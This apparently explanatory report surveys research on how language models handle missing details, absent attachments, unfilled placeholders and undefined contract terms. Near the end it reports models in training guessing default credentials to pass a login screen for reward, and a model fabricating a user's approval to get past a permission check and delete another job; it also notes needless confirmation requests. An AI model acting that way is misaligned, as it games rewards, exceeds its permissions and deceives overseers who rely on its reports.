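How long a question delays the work also varies. In a chat, the user may answer within seconds, but a question from an agent working overnight might hold up the job until morning. If the answer would come too late to be useful, the model has to choose between guessing and leaving the task undone. Leaving it undone is worth zero, so guessing is better when p is greater than L/(V + L). For the draft, the required confidence drops from 0.92 to 0.17, but for the email it drops only from 0.9999 to 0.999.

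Looking something up usually takes much less of the user's time than answering a question. If searching the user's sent mail would settle the matter in six seconds, the model should search first unless it is more than 99% sure, even for a draft. So an agent should be much more willing to check a folder or an address book than to interrupt someone.

The risk of guessing also grows with the number of missing details. Suppose a report depends on five of them, the model has an independent 95% chance of guessing each one correctly, and any mistake spoils the whole report. If only one detail were missing, the expected loss from guessing would be 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 minutes, so a one-minute question wouldn't be worthwhile. But the chance of getting all five right is only 77%, which raises the expected loss to 2.7 minutes. If the user can answer all five questions in one message in two minutes, the model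 should ask.

The biggest assumption is that the model can estimate p. The estimate only needs to be right on average, because the expected loss rises linearly with the chance of error. The main problem is overconfidence. If a model's confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 85%, it will guess at the draft and lose 1.8 minutes on average when asking would have taken one, which is annoying but tolerable.

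With the email, even a much smaller error in the model's confidence matters. If the model's estimated accuracy is 99.99% and the true figure is 99.9%, guessing loses about ten minutes on average, ten times as long as asking takes. Confirming an error rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 comparable guesses without a mistake, and nobody has such a record for one user's address book. The 81% accuracy of Nguyen and colleagues' classifier is far below what the email requires. For actions like this, it is sensible to resolve the reference before acting, however confident the model appears.

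### What models do when a detail is missing

Song and colleagues studied how agents respond to missing information in 86 everyday tasks. Eighteen models each did every task three times. A second model played the user and had private facts that the agent could learn by asking. A grader found the first missing fact that could change the result and labelled the agent's first response to it. The labels are approximate. Across all the behaviours in the study, the grader matched the majority of three human annotators 83.5% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed only 63% of the time.

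When a detail was missing, 14 of the models in the study went ahead and flagged an assumption in an average of 35.5% of cases. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to do this, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gap without mentioning it. Song and colleagues describe a traveller without a car who might book accommodation based on a travel plan, then discover that the plan assumes she can drive. The study doesn't measure whether the assumptions were correct, so some of the unflagged guesses may have been right.

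One of their examples shows a way to avoid both guessing and asking. A parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use automatically but didn't name the device. Claude asked which one it was, while GPT gave instructions for several. GPT's answer gives the parent more to read, but the parent doesn't have to wait or answer a question. This approach works for instructions when there are only a few possibilities, but it would be a poor way to handle a request that could refer to any of three people called Alex.

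A model's description of how it handles gaps may not match what it does. When the researchers gave the same 14 models a multiple-choice questionnaire about their typical behaviour, the models chose "proceeds with flagged assumptions" in 62.1% of replies, but the observed rate was 35.5%. The mismatch was larger for questions to the user. The models reported asking questions both before and after their first substantial answer in 91.4% of replies, but they did so in only 15.9% of cases.

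Telling a model to behave differently may not work well either. Song and colleagues instructed two of Google's Gemma 4 models to handle missing information in whichever way they normally used least. The larger model did so 11.6% of the time, up from 1.6%, while the smaller model stayed at 1.6%. When told to fill the answer with decorative symbols, both models did so more than 96% of the time. The test is demanding because it asks for each model's rarest behaviour, and it covers only one model family. Still, a developer who adds "state your assumptions" to a prompt should check that the model does it.

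*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice that a reference has no clear referent. It pairs images with instructions that seem reasonable until one looks closely. In 142 of the 654 items, the instruction refers to an object that isn't in the picture, such as a keyboard on an office desk that has none. In another 82, the instruction fits several objects equally well. The photographs for these items show two to four objects of the same kind, none more than twice as large as another, so that no object is the obvious choice. The remaining items contain contradictory information or ask for something impossible.

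A model got credit if its answer mentioned the problem. OpenAI's o3 did so for 28.2% of the absent objects and 37.8% of the ambiguous references, and GPT-4o did so for 44.4% and 37.0%. When the researchers asked directly whether the object was present, or whether several objects fitted the instruction, both models scored at least 90%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models can spot these problems but don't use that ability unless prompted.

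The direct questions make the models look somewhat better than they are. Every item has a flaw, so the right answer to "Is the object present?" is always no, and the right answer to "Do several objects fit?" is always yes. Qwen2.5-VL, a small model, scored 96.5% on absent objects but only 18.3% on ambiguous references, which suggests that it tends to say no. That tendency can't explain the results of o3, which scored above 96% on both. But a direct question also specifies what to look for, and working that out may be the hardest part of the task.

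Yan and colleagues also suggest that stronger models often recognise a problem while reasoning but leave it out of the answer. They had the models write their reasoning separately from their answers and scored both. Over the whole test, GPT-4o mentioned the flaw 23 percentage points more often in its reasoning than in its answers, and o3 did so 15 points more often. Most of this gap came from the contradictions. For absent objects, the gap was 5 points for GPT-4o and zero for o3, and for ambiguous references it was 12 points and 1 point. When o3's answer doesn't mention a missing object, its written reasoning usually doesn't either, so there is little sign that o3 recognises the problem and leaves it out.

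Instructing the models to be cautious and to question the user's request raised o3's score on absent objects by 22.5 points and GPT-4o's by 9.9, but both models did slightly worse on ambiguous references. A general warning may lead a model to check whether an object exists, but not whether the request could refer to more than one.

Requiring the models to ask a question produced the largest gains. When o3 could choose between asking and answering, it asked in only 13.8% of cases, although 98.9% of its questions were about the hidden problem. Its overall score rose by just over one point, to 32.8%. GPT-4o asked about half the time and reached 58.2%. When the prompt required a question, o3's score rose to 94.6% and GPT-4o's to 96.3%. These scores measure whether the question was relevant, not whether the model then did the task correctly.

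Smaller models asked worse questions. When they had a choice, only 39% of LLaVA-NeXT's questions concerned the hidden problem, which weakens the case for asking. If a question has a probability q of settling the matter and otherwise provides no information, it is worth asking only when q(1 − p)(V + L) exceeds c. With q = 0.39 and the draft example's values for V, L and c, a model should guess once p is above 0.79, rather than 0.92.

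### When models ask too much

The gain from requiring a question may be smaller in practice, because every request in that test calls for one. Most real requests are fine, and a model that always had to ask would interrupt those users unnecessarily. The times from the draft example give a rough idea of when the requirement would be worthwhile. It raised o3's rate of catching problems by 63 percentage points, and each problem caught saves 12 minutes, so it would save about 7.6 minutes per flawed request. But it adds one minute to every request, so it would save time overall only if more than about 13% of requests had a hidden problem like those in the test. If each mistake cost as much as the misdirected contract, one flawed request in about 6,300 would be enough to justify the requirement.

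A fair test of when a model asks for clarification has to include ordinary requests that need no question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind. OpenAI took users' conversations with the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. One label was "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a behaviour OpenAI had already found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

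OpenAI classes asking for confirmation the user has already given as a deceptive behaviour, which is surprising. A model that asks "Shall I go ahead?" after being told to go ahead wastes the user's time, but it doesn't obviously mislead her. The classification at least means that OpenAI counts needless questions as a fault. A benchmark can't detect that fault if it gives credit for every relevant question and never includes a request that was clear to begin with.

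The system card also reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 when OpenAI tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own marking scheme. GPT-5.4 gave more precise answers when the user had already supplied enough information, and it was better at asking for context before referring someone to a doctor. But it was worse at asking when information might be missing.

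The overall scores hardly show this. On the full test, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 63.3%. On a version limited to criteria that doctors broadly agree on, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%. GPT-5.4's answers were also about a quarter longer, so less questioning may not account for all of the difference. A developer who saw only the averages would probably conclude the two models were interchangeable. In a symptom checker, where users often forget to mention what else they are taking, GPT-5.4's weakness could matter more than its strengths.

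How often a model should ask depends on the application, and OpenAI now lets developers make part of that decision. When its models operate a computer, they sometimes stop to ask the user to confirm an action. Earlier models learned a single policy for when to ask during training. GPT-5.4 instead follows written policies. OpenAI sets one for high-risk actions, which it can update quickly if it finds a problem, and developers using the API can supply their own.

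This division fits the formula. The model can see the conversation, so it is best placed to estimate p, however roughly, while the developer knows much more about L and c. The developer of an email assistant can tell the model to search, open and draft without asking, but to confirm the recipient before it sends anything outside the company. The developer might let it skip the confirmation for a message to the user's own address, where a mistake would do almost no harm. These rules are only instructions to the model, so they offer less protection than a confirmation step that the surrounding software enforces.

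## Images, files and template fields that never reached the model

A policy on when to ask questions helps only if the model detects that it needs to ask one. When a contract doesn't reach the model, the user can't warn it, because she thinks she attached the file.

An attachment goes through several steps before a model can read it. The browser uploads the file, a server stores it, and a program extracts the text or resizes the image. Another program then assembles the request from the user's message, the earlier conversation and the extracted contents. Any of these steps can fail without stopping the next one. For example, suppose a user uploads a scanned contract and asks for a summary. Each page is a picture, so an extraction program that can't read text in images returns nothing. The model then receives an ordinary-looking request to summarise the contract, but none of the contract's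 text.

Some chat services automatically turn a long piece of pasted text into a file. One user filed a bug report saying that the assistant received only the file's metadata, such as its title, and none of the text. The same thing happened with several models, so the user blamed the software the models shared. In the user's example, the model handled the problem well by replying that it could see a document called "Shipping Container Battery Market Value and Use" but had no access to the contents.

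Images can also disappear inside a larger system. For example, a hospital's assistant might pass X-ray questions to a specialised model but forward only the text, so that model receives "What does this X-ray show?" without the X-ray. An application might also drop old images from a long conversation to save space, so the model no longer has the first photo when the user asks how her rash compares with it.

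### Unfilled placeholders

Companies that send many similar requests usually write a template, such as "Write a friendly reply to {{customer_name}} about order {{order_number}}." For each request, a program replaces the placeholders with values from the customer's record. This step, called rendering, fails if, say, the field is named customer_name in the template and customerName in the record. Some template software then leaves the placeholder in the text, and some deletes it.

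A leftover placeholder is better than a missing name because its braces show that the field was not filled. If the name is missing, the only clue is the odd grammar of "Write a friendly reply to about order 4471." An empty optional field may leave no clue. When a template ends with "Notes from earlier calls:" and nothing follows, the notes may have failed to load, or the customer may never have called. Strict rendering, which stops a request when a required field has no value, would catch the missing name but not a name left over from the previous customer.

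A placeholder isn't always a mistake. Someone who asks for a letter to {{customer_name}} may be writing a template and want the braces to stay. If the model writes "Dear Sarah" instead, the user has to put the placeholder back. If the braces came from a rendering fault, "Dear Sarah" may go out to a customer called Tomasz. Keeping the placeholder is right for a template. After a rendering fault, it is embarrassing if nobody checks the letter, but anyone who does will see what went wrong.

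### Describing images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models describe an image they never received. The paper calls such a description a mirage if the model neither expresses doubt nor mentions that the image is missing. The fabrication rests on the unstated assumption that the image arrived.

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and birds to circuit diagrams and handwriting. A typical one is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as text alone, with no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" when a question could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the categories, the models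 confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time.

Some of the descriptions were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, a crowd of exactly 98 people and a handwritten reminder to check the expiry date on the milk. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with anatomical details that were correct for that tissue. Checking against a second model would have exposed these inventions because the answers would have differed, as they do when a model guesses repeatedly at a birthday.

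The 60% figure depends partly on the scoring. GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every reply that did neither counted as a mirage. Under that rule, a reply that only told the user to see a doctor could count as a mirage even if it described no X-ray, while "this might be a hawk" would not count, although the model had received no image. The examples Asadi and colleagues publish are clear inventions, but the rule makes the exact rate less certain.

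Small changes to the prompt had a large effect. When the researchers repeated the test with the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", which usually improves accuracy when there is an image, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A developer might well add that sentence to stop a model from making things up, but when the image is missing, it implies that there is visual evidence to use.

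Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question also raised the rates sharply. The researchers ran their main tests through the developer interfaces that connect software to a model. In the companies' own chat products, the models noticed missing images more often, and Asadi and colleagues suspect that the companies have added safeguards there. But adding the attachment count to the message made mirages about as common in the chat products as through the developer interfaces.

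This matters for the metadata fault because software often counts the files the user selected, not the files that reached the model. The count then falsely suggests that the image is there. Metadata doesn't always mislead, since the model in the bug report received a title and still detected that the text was missing. But a count taken from the final request would be safer, and a note that the upload had failed would be even safer.

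### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues studied which diagnoses a model invents when a medical image is missing. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe the image and give a final diagnosis for five kinds of image: skin moles, heart tracings, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies naming a disease outnumbered them in total. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often.

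This bias may be partly reasonable. Someone who wants a diagnosis for "my skin mole" is more likely than average to have something wrong with it, and medical images in textbooks and papers mostly show diseases. Even a model perfectly calibrated to such material would lean towards disease. The harm comes from presenting that prior as something visible in the patient's photo. The finding is also narrower than the headline rate, because it covers one model and only prompts that claimed one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. In another example from the same paper, GPT-5 reported nothing wrong on a nonexistent chest X-ray. A false all-clear could be more dangerous than a false alarm if it persuades someone to skip a follow-up.

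A smaller project at Carnegie Mellon University found much lower rates. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes how Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images that he had not attached. He used 12 simulated patients who differed in age, gender and race. The models declined in 82% of about 11,700 replies because no image was attached, and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%, or roughly 2,100.

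The invented diagnoses varied with the patient's description. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every reply to a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole, and GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients with chest X-ray questions. These figures are high for a study in which the models declined in 82% of replies. Either they cover only the replies that gave a diagnosis, or the invented diagnoses were concentrated in a few combinations of model, patient and image. If they were concentrated, the 18% average would hide some requests that almost always produced an invented diagnosis.

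A doctor would also use age and race as evidence, but they change only the prior, which should still favor a harmless mole. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 moles becomes melanoma. The chance is higher for an older man who is worried enough to ask, but surely not high enough to justify the same diagnosis almost every time. Repeated sampling would also miss this kind of guess, because the answers agree.

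The prompts could explain much of the gap between 18% and more than 60%. Vohra's questions were all medical, while Phantom-0 also includes questions about birds and newspapers, and developers have probably trained models to be more cautious about diagnosing a patient than about naming a bird. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised most of the models in Phantom-0 to 90% or more, so a modest difference in how the two studies mentioned the image could also produce a gap this large.

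Differences in scoring could explain some of the rest. A reply that refused to diagnose anyone but never mentioned the image might count as a refusal for Vohra and as a mirage for Asadi and colleagues. A hedged reply, such as "this could be melanoma, though I can't be certain", would be scored the opposite way. The model versions may also have differed. Sapio doesn't give Vohra's prompts or scoring rules, so these explanations are only plausible.

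Before either study, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's older o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Yet Asadi and colleagues found high mirage rates in every model they tested, including GPT-5. A model that detects missing charts may therefore still describe an X-ray it never received, so a developer whose product handles receipts should test it with missing receipts.

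### Right answers without the image

An invented description can still lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. The prompts still referred to the images, and the multiple-choice prompts required the model to select exactly one answer, so it couldn't validly abstain. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

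The table shows three of the models on three of the benchmarks, using counts that Asadi and colleagues report for a later part of the study. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM covers medical cases and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. Random guessing would score 20% on the first two, which offer five answers per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which offers four. The last column gives the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting this chance score from each.

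| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
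| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Every model beat chance without the images, but the last column is less striking than the 70% to 80% average. Chance matters even more on VQA-RAD, another of the benchmarks, because its questions are yes-or-no and random guessing would score 50%. The counts also seem inconsistent with the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the extra accuracy the images provided. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain on MedXpertQA-MM was also larger than its score without images. The claim and the counts may come from separate runs.

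Models can do this because the text of a question often reveals the answer. It may describe the patient's symptoms or include answer options that make no sense. Some questions were probably also in the training data, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. To test how much such clues help, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions it hadn't seen, it outperformed the leading image-reading models and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned how the people and programs that wrote the benchmark phrase their questions, which would not make it fit to read X-rays.

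A developer who looks only at accuracy can miss a broken image upload. If a fault removed every image from MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score would fall from 61.5% to 43.8%, and a team could easily attribute the lower score to a weak model. Developers can measure how much of the score depends on the images by running the same questions without them.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning existing benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This left only 23% to 26% of the questions in the three benchmarks in the table. Luck explains much of the loss, because if three models guessed independently and at random among five answers, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, since their text had led all three models to wrong answers. Even with the images, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the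 remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance. The researchers point out that the cleaned sets are useful for comparing the models involved but don't measure how well any model sees.

### Pretending and guessing

The researchers then compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 the same questions without images. The first prompt referred to the image as if it were there. The second added that the image was gone and told the model to take its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better with the first prompt in 23, worse in five and equally well in two.

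This seems odd, because both prompts contain the same information about the right answer. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in at least two ways. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the text. When it behaves as if it had an image, it also draws on subtler patterns in how the benchmark was built.

Researchers who build benchmarks often ask a model to guess without the image, then throw out the questions it gets right. This method probably keeps many questions that don't need an image, because GPT-5.1 answered more questions correctly when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing.

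The evidence that the model works in two separate ways is much weaker. In the second prompt, the researchers said that the image was missing, invited a guess and asked for a reason. They also left in the instructions to answer from the image, which contradicted the new ones. Any of these changes, or the contradiction, could have lowered the score, and they tested the prompt on only one model. Changing one instruction at a time would help separate the effects. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism.

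The result also doesn't show that a model helps users by pretending to see an image. The extra points come from patterns in exam questions, and a patient who asks what her X-ray shows gives the model no answer options or examiner's phrasing. Even on the benchmark, a model that picks the right option may justify it by citing a shadow on a lung that it never saw, which a doctor would reasonably take as evidence.

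### Anthropic's tests of missing input

Anthropic calls this kind of error an input hallucination and reported a test for it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises the test, which has two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in one set require a tool the model doesn't have, such as one for reading files or querying a database. Prompts in the other refer to missing context, either an absent attachment or an unfilled placeholder. The score is the percentage of replies that don't invent what is missing.

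The next table combines that summary with scores for Claude Opus 4.7 from a news article, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). "At most" marks scores that can't exceed the best result among the earlier models.

| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | at most 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% | at most 80.8% |
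| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | at most 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at most 61.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |

The biggest change is in the first set, where earlier models often wrote out a tool call and its result as if they had run it. But Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 beat both. On missing context, Opus 4.7 scored two points below Mythos Preview, a difference of about ten prompts in 500 that could easily be chance.

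The chart of these results in the Mythos Preview card has a label that calls them hallucination rates, which is almost certainly wrong. The label would mean that Mythos Preview invented missing context 93.8% of the time and was the worst model tested. The chart's title suggests the opposite, and hugobowne reports that Mythos Preview typically told the user it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Another chart in the card has the same problem, with a "dishonesty rate" of 80.0% for a test on which Mythos Preview did best.

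These figures are easy to misread. The news article on Opus 4.7 presents 91.8% as a good score but then refers to "input hallucination rates around 90 percent" at Anthropic, when the model's actual rates were 10.5% and 8.2%. The article also compares Anthropic's rates with those in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, where up to 5.8% of responses contained incorrect information with web browsing and up to 10.9% without it. OpenAI's rates count factual errors, so the comparison doesn't show which company's models handle a missing file better.

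At an 8.2% failure rate, Opus 4.7 would make up the contents of about eight attachments a day if a service received 10,000 daily and lost 1% of them. Cutting the losses to 0.1% would reduce that to about one a day without any change to the model.

Anthropic designed this test, ran it on its own models and published the results, so the scores need independent confirmation. Like the image test by Yan and colleagues, it includes no ordinary requests, so a model that always said it couldn't see the attachment would score 100%.

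Later system cards give less detail on this point. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has separate sections on factual hallucinations, overconfidence and lazy investigation but none on missing input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, also has no such section, but its summary reports that the model is less likely to hallucinate inputs than its predecessors.

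That finding comes from an automated audit. For each model tested, a second model runs about 4,100 simulated scenarios and a third scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. The audit therefore suggests that the trend has continued, but developers can't use it to predict how often a model will fail in their own systems.

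The September card also describes a missing input that the models handled much worse. Some training tasks on a simulated computer opened with a login screen, but the prompt didn't include a username or password. Models that guessed common combinations, such as "admin" and "admin123", could get past the screen and earn a reward. When Anthropic tested this on other simulated computers, all its production models tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials every time. This is direct evidence that training can reward guessing, while the survey of public benchmarks by Kalai and colleagues provided only indirect evidence. Anthropic has since removed the faulty tasks until it can fix them and added others that discourage the behaviour.

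In a much rarer case, the missing input was the user's permission. Fable 5.1 was working inside Anthropic on an experiment that needed more computing power, and it tried to delete another job to free some up. The software required the user's explicit approval, so Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of the user approving the deletion, but the user had never written those words. Anthropic found this and similar ways around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The check failed because it relied on the model's account of what the user had said, when it could have searched the user's own messages for the approval.

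## Terms whose definition lies outside the passage shown

Software can detect that an X-ray failed to upload by counting the attachments. A missing definition is harder to detect because the request looks complete. In the distribution agreement described earlier, the clause on reporting misuse of the Trademarks seems to cover a copycat name, but the missing definition limits "Trademarks" to the names in Exhibit A.

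Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, whether the distributor must report a copycat name that isn't on the list. The model answered wrongly when given only the clause and correctly once the definition was added. It similarly misjudged how long a contract required insurance to stay in force when it wasn't given the contract's definition of "Term" as the period from the Signing Date to the End Date.

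### How retrieval loses the definition

Some retrieval systems choose passages by counting the words each passage shares with the question. Others turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts on similar subjects, and compare the lists. Hybrid methods combine the two.

The reporting clause scores well on the question about the copycat name because both are about reporting misuse. The definition shares little with the question beyond the word "Trademarks", which probably appears in many other clauses too. Exhibit A, a bare list of names, shares even less. So the passage that determines the answer can easily be left out.

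Wu and Xiao tested retrieval on CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts, with eight passages per question. Only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets contained the relevant definition.

Longer passages solve only part of the problem. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that similarity is symmetric, while legal dependence runs one way. An item in a list needs the clause that introduces the list, but the clause doesn't need any particular item. Retrieving a whole article keeps the item with its introductory clause but can still miss definitions, exceptions and cross-references in other articles. The paper recommends that retrieval software follow labelled links from each passage to the text it depends on.

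*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) measured how retrieval affects accuracy on questions about credit-card agreements. With the whole agreement, 75.5% of the answers were within 0.2% of the correct figure. With eight retrieved excerpts of about 900 tokens each, 72.9% were. A manual check traced the drop mainly to conditions, exceptions and links between sections that the excerpts had left out. Retrieval also removes distracting text, so the loss from missing context may be larger than the net drop.

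### Familiar words with new meanings

Wu and Xiao built multiple-choice questions from four sources. Three were real: the CUAD contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities and the documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange. For the fourth, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. This let them decide in advance which terms would be familiar words with a new meaning, made-up words or words with their usual meaning. Each question had four options and tested a consequence of the term's local meaning.

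The main models were GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and two versions of DeepSeek Flash. The researchers first used 1,244 questions written by people to check whether the models could apply a new meaning stated in the prompt. GPT-5.6-terra did so 95.0% of the time, GPT-6-astra 99.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. So at least the GPT models rarely have difficulty applying a definition they are given.

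The next table shows how often two of the models answered wrongly on the invented vocabularies without the definition.

| Kind of term | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Familiar word with its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The models did better than random guessing among four options, which would be wrong 75% of the time, so they inferred a lot about the made-up words from the surrounding text. They had to rely on that text because their training gave them no usual meaning for these words. With a familiar word, a model has a strong prior toward the usual meaning. If a restaurant group used "cover" to mean a replacement waiter, a model would probably still read "we need six covers tonight" as six diners, because that reading makes sense in the sentence.

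A system that looks up only rare words would find made-up terms but miss familiar words defined outside the passage, which cause more errors.

The researchers chose meanings that conflict with the usual ones, which partly explains the size of the gap. The Reddit results are less clear. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 34.3% of the questions about glossary terms wrong, compared with 23.5% for other words from the same communities. GPT-6-astra's rates were almost equal, at 14.8% and 14.3%. That model may have learned much of the slang in training, but many of the Reddit questions have doubtful answer keys.

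Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6-terra would get 13.2% of their 6,529 contract questions wrong without the definition. They wrote those questions to test definitions, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary questions about contracts.

### The same wrong answer ten times

An error is stable if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. To measure this, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash give its most probable answer to each of 761 questions about the invented vocabularies, and it got 229 wrong. They then drew ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 1. In 93 of the 229 cases, all ten were the same wrong answer.

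| Kind of term | First answer wrong | Same wrong answer in all ten samples | Majority still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 168 of 461 | 74 (44%) | 110 (65%) |
| Made-up word | 40 of 158 | 12 (30%) | 23 (58%) |
| Familiar word with its usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 7 (33%) | 9 (43%) |
| All | 229 of 761 | 93 (41%) | 142 (62%) |

Majority voting removes mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. It can't remove mistakes that come from the model's prior, such as the guesses at a notice period, because every vote comes from the same prior. Voting left 142 of the 229 errors in place.

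Even the 87 corrections probably make voting look better than it is. In 61 of them, all ten samples gave the right answer, although what was supposedly the model's most probable answer had been wrong. That would be very unlikely if only the temperature had changed, so something else may have differed between the two runs. In those 61 cases, asking once more would have worked as well as a vote of ten. The samples disagreed in only the other 26.

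Wu and Xiao also tested whether disagreement among the samples or low stated confidence could warn of an error. On 456 of the questions, both signals ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For familiar words with new meanings, disagreement scored 0.56 and stated confidence 0.46. The 0.46 score is based on only 69 errors and is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

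This is probably because the model's confidence depends on how well an answer fits the text it is given. The wrong answer about the copycat name fits the reporting clause very well.

Results for Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, are consistent with this. Without a definition, its confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66 on the three sets of questions tested. When the researchers supplied a short explanation drafted from the source, the AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.87. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on confidence. But a developer who uses confidence to decide when to look up a definition has to rely on it before the lookup, when it predicted errors less well.

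A second model isn't a reliable check on the first. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 29%. Some of the overlap must come from hard questions, but two models that have both learned the usual meaning of a word will often make the same mistake about it.

### Supplying the definition

The researchers compared three kinds of note that might help a model: the source's own definition, a gloss (a short explanation) that a model had drafted from the source, and a gloss that the answering model wrote without seeing the source. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash on the invented vocabularies and of V4.1 Flash on the other two sets.

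| Questions | No note | Source definition | Gloss drafted from the source | Gloss from the model's own prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabularies (761) | 69.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit glossary terms (851) | 65.7% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 61.6% |
| Exchange documentation (250) | 67.2% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% |

On the invented vocabularies, the model's own definitions fixed 86 errors and turned 79 correct answers into errors. Asking a model to define its terms before it answers is a weak precaution when the definition is missing, because the model mostly writes down what it already assumed the terms meant.

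Some of the gain from the source may come from matching words. On 456 of the invented-vocabulary questions, picking the option that shared the most words with the drafted gloss gave the right answer 69% of the time. The researchers then looked at 180 questions where none of the three notes pointed to an option through shared words. Accuracy was 61.7% with no note, 91.1% with the source definition, 88.3% with the drafted gloss and 54.4% with the model's own. The source text clearly helps even without matching words, though other clues may remain.

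On the Reddit questions, the drafted definition did much worse than the original entry. It turned 58 correct answers into wrong ones, compared with nine for the original. A team that builds a glossary by having a model summarise its documents could lose much of the glossary's benefit, so it should keep the original wording.

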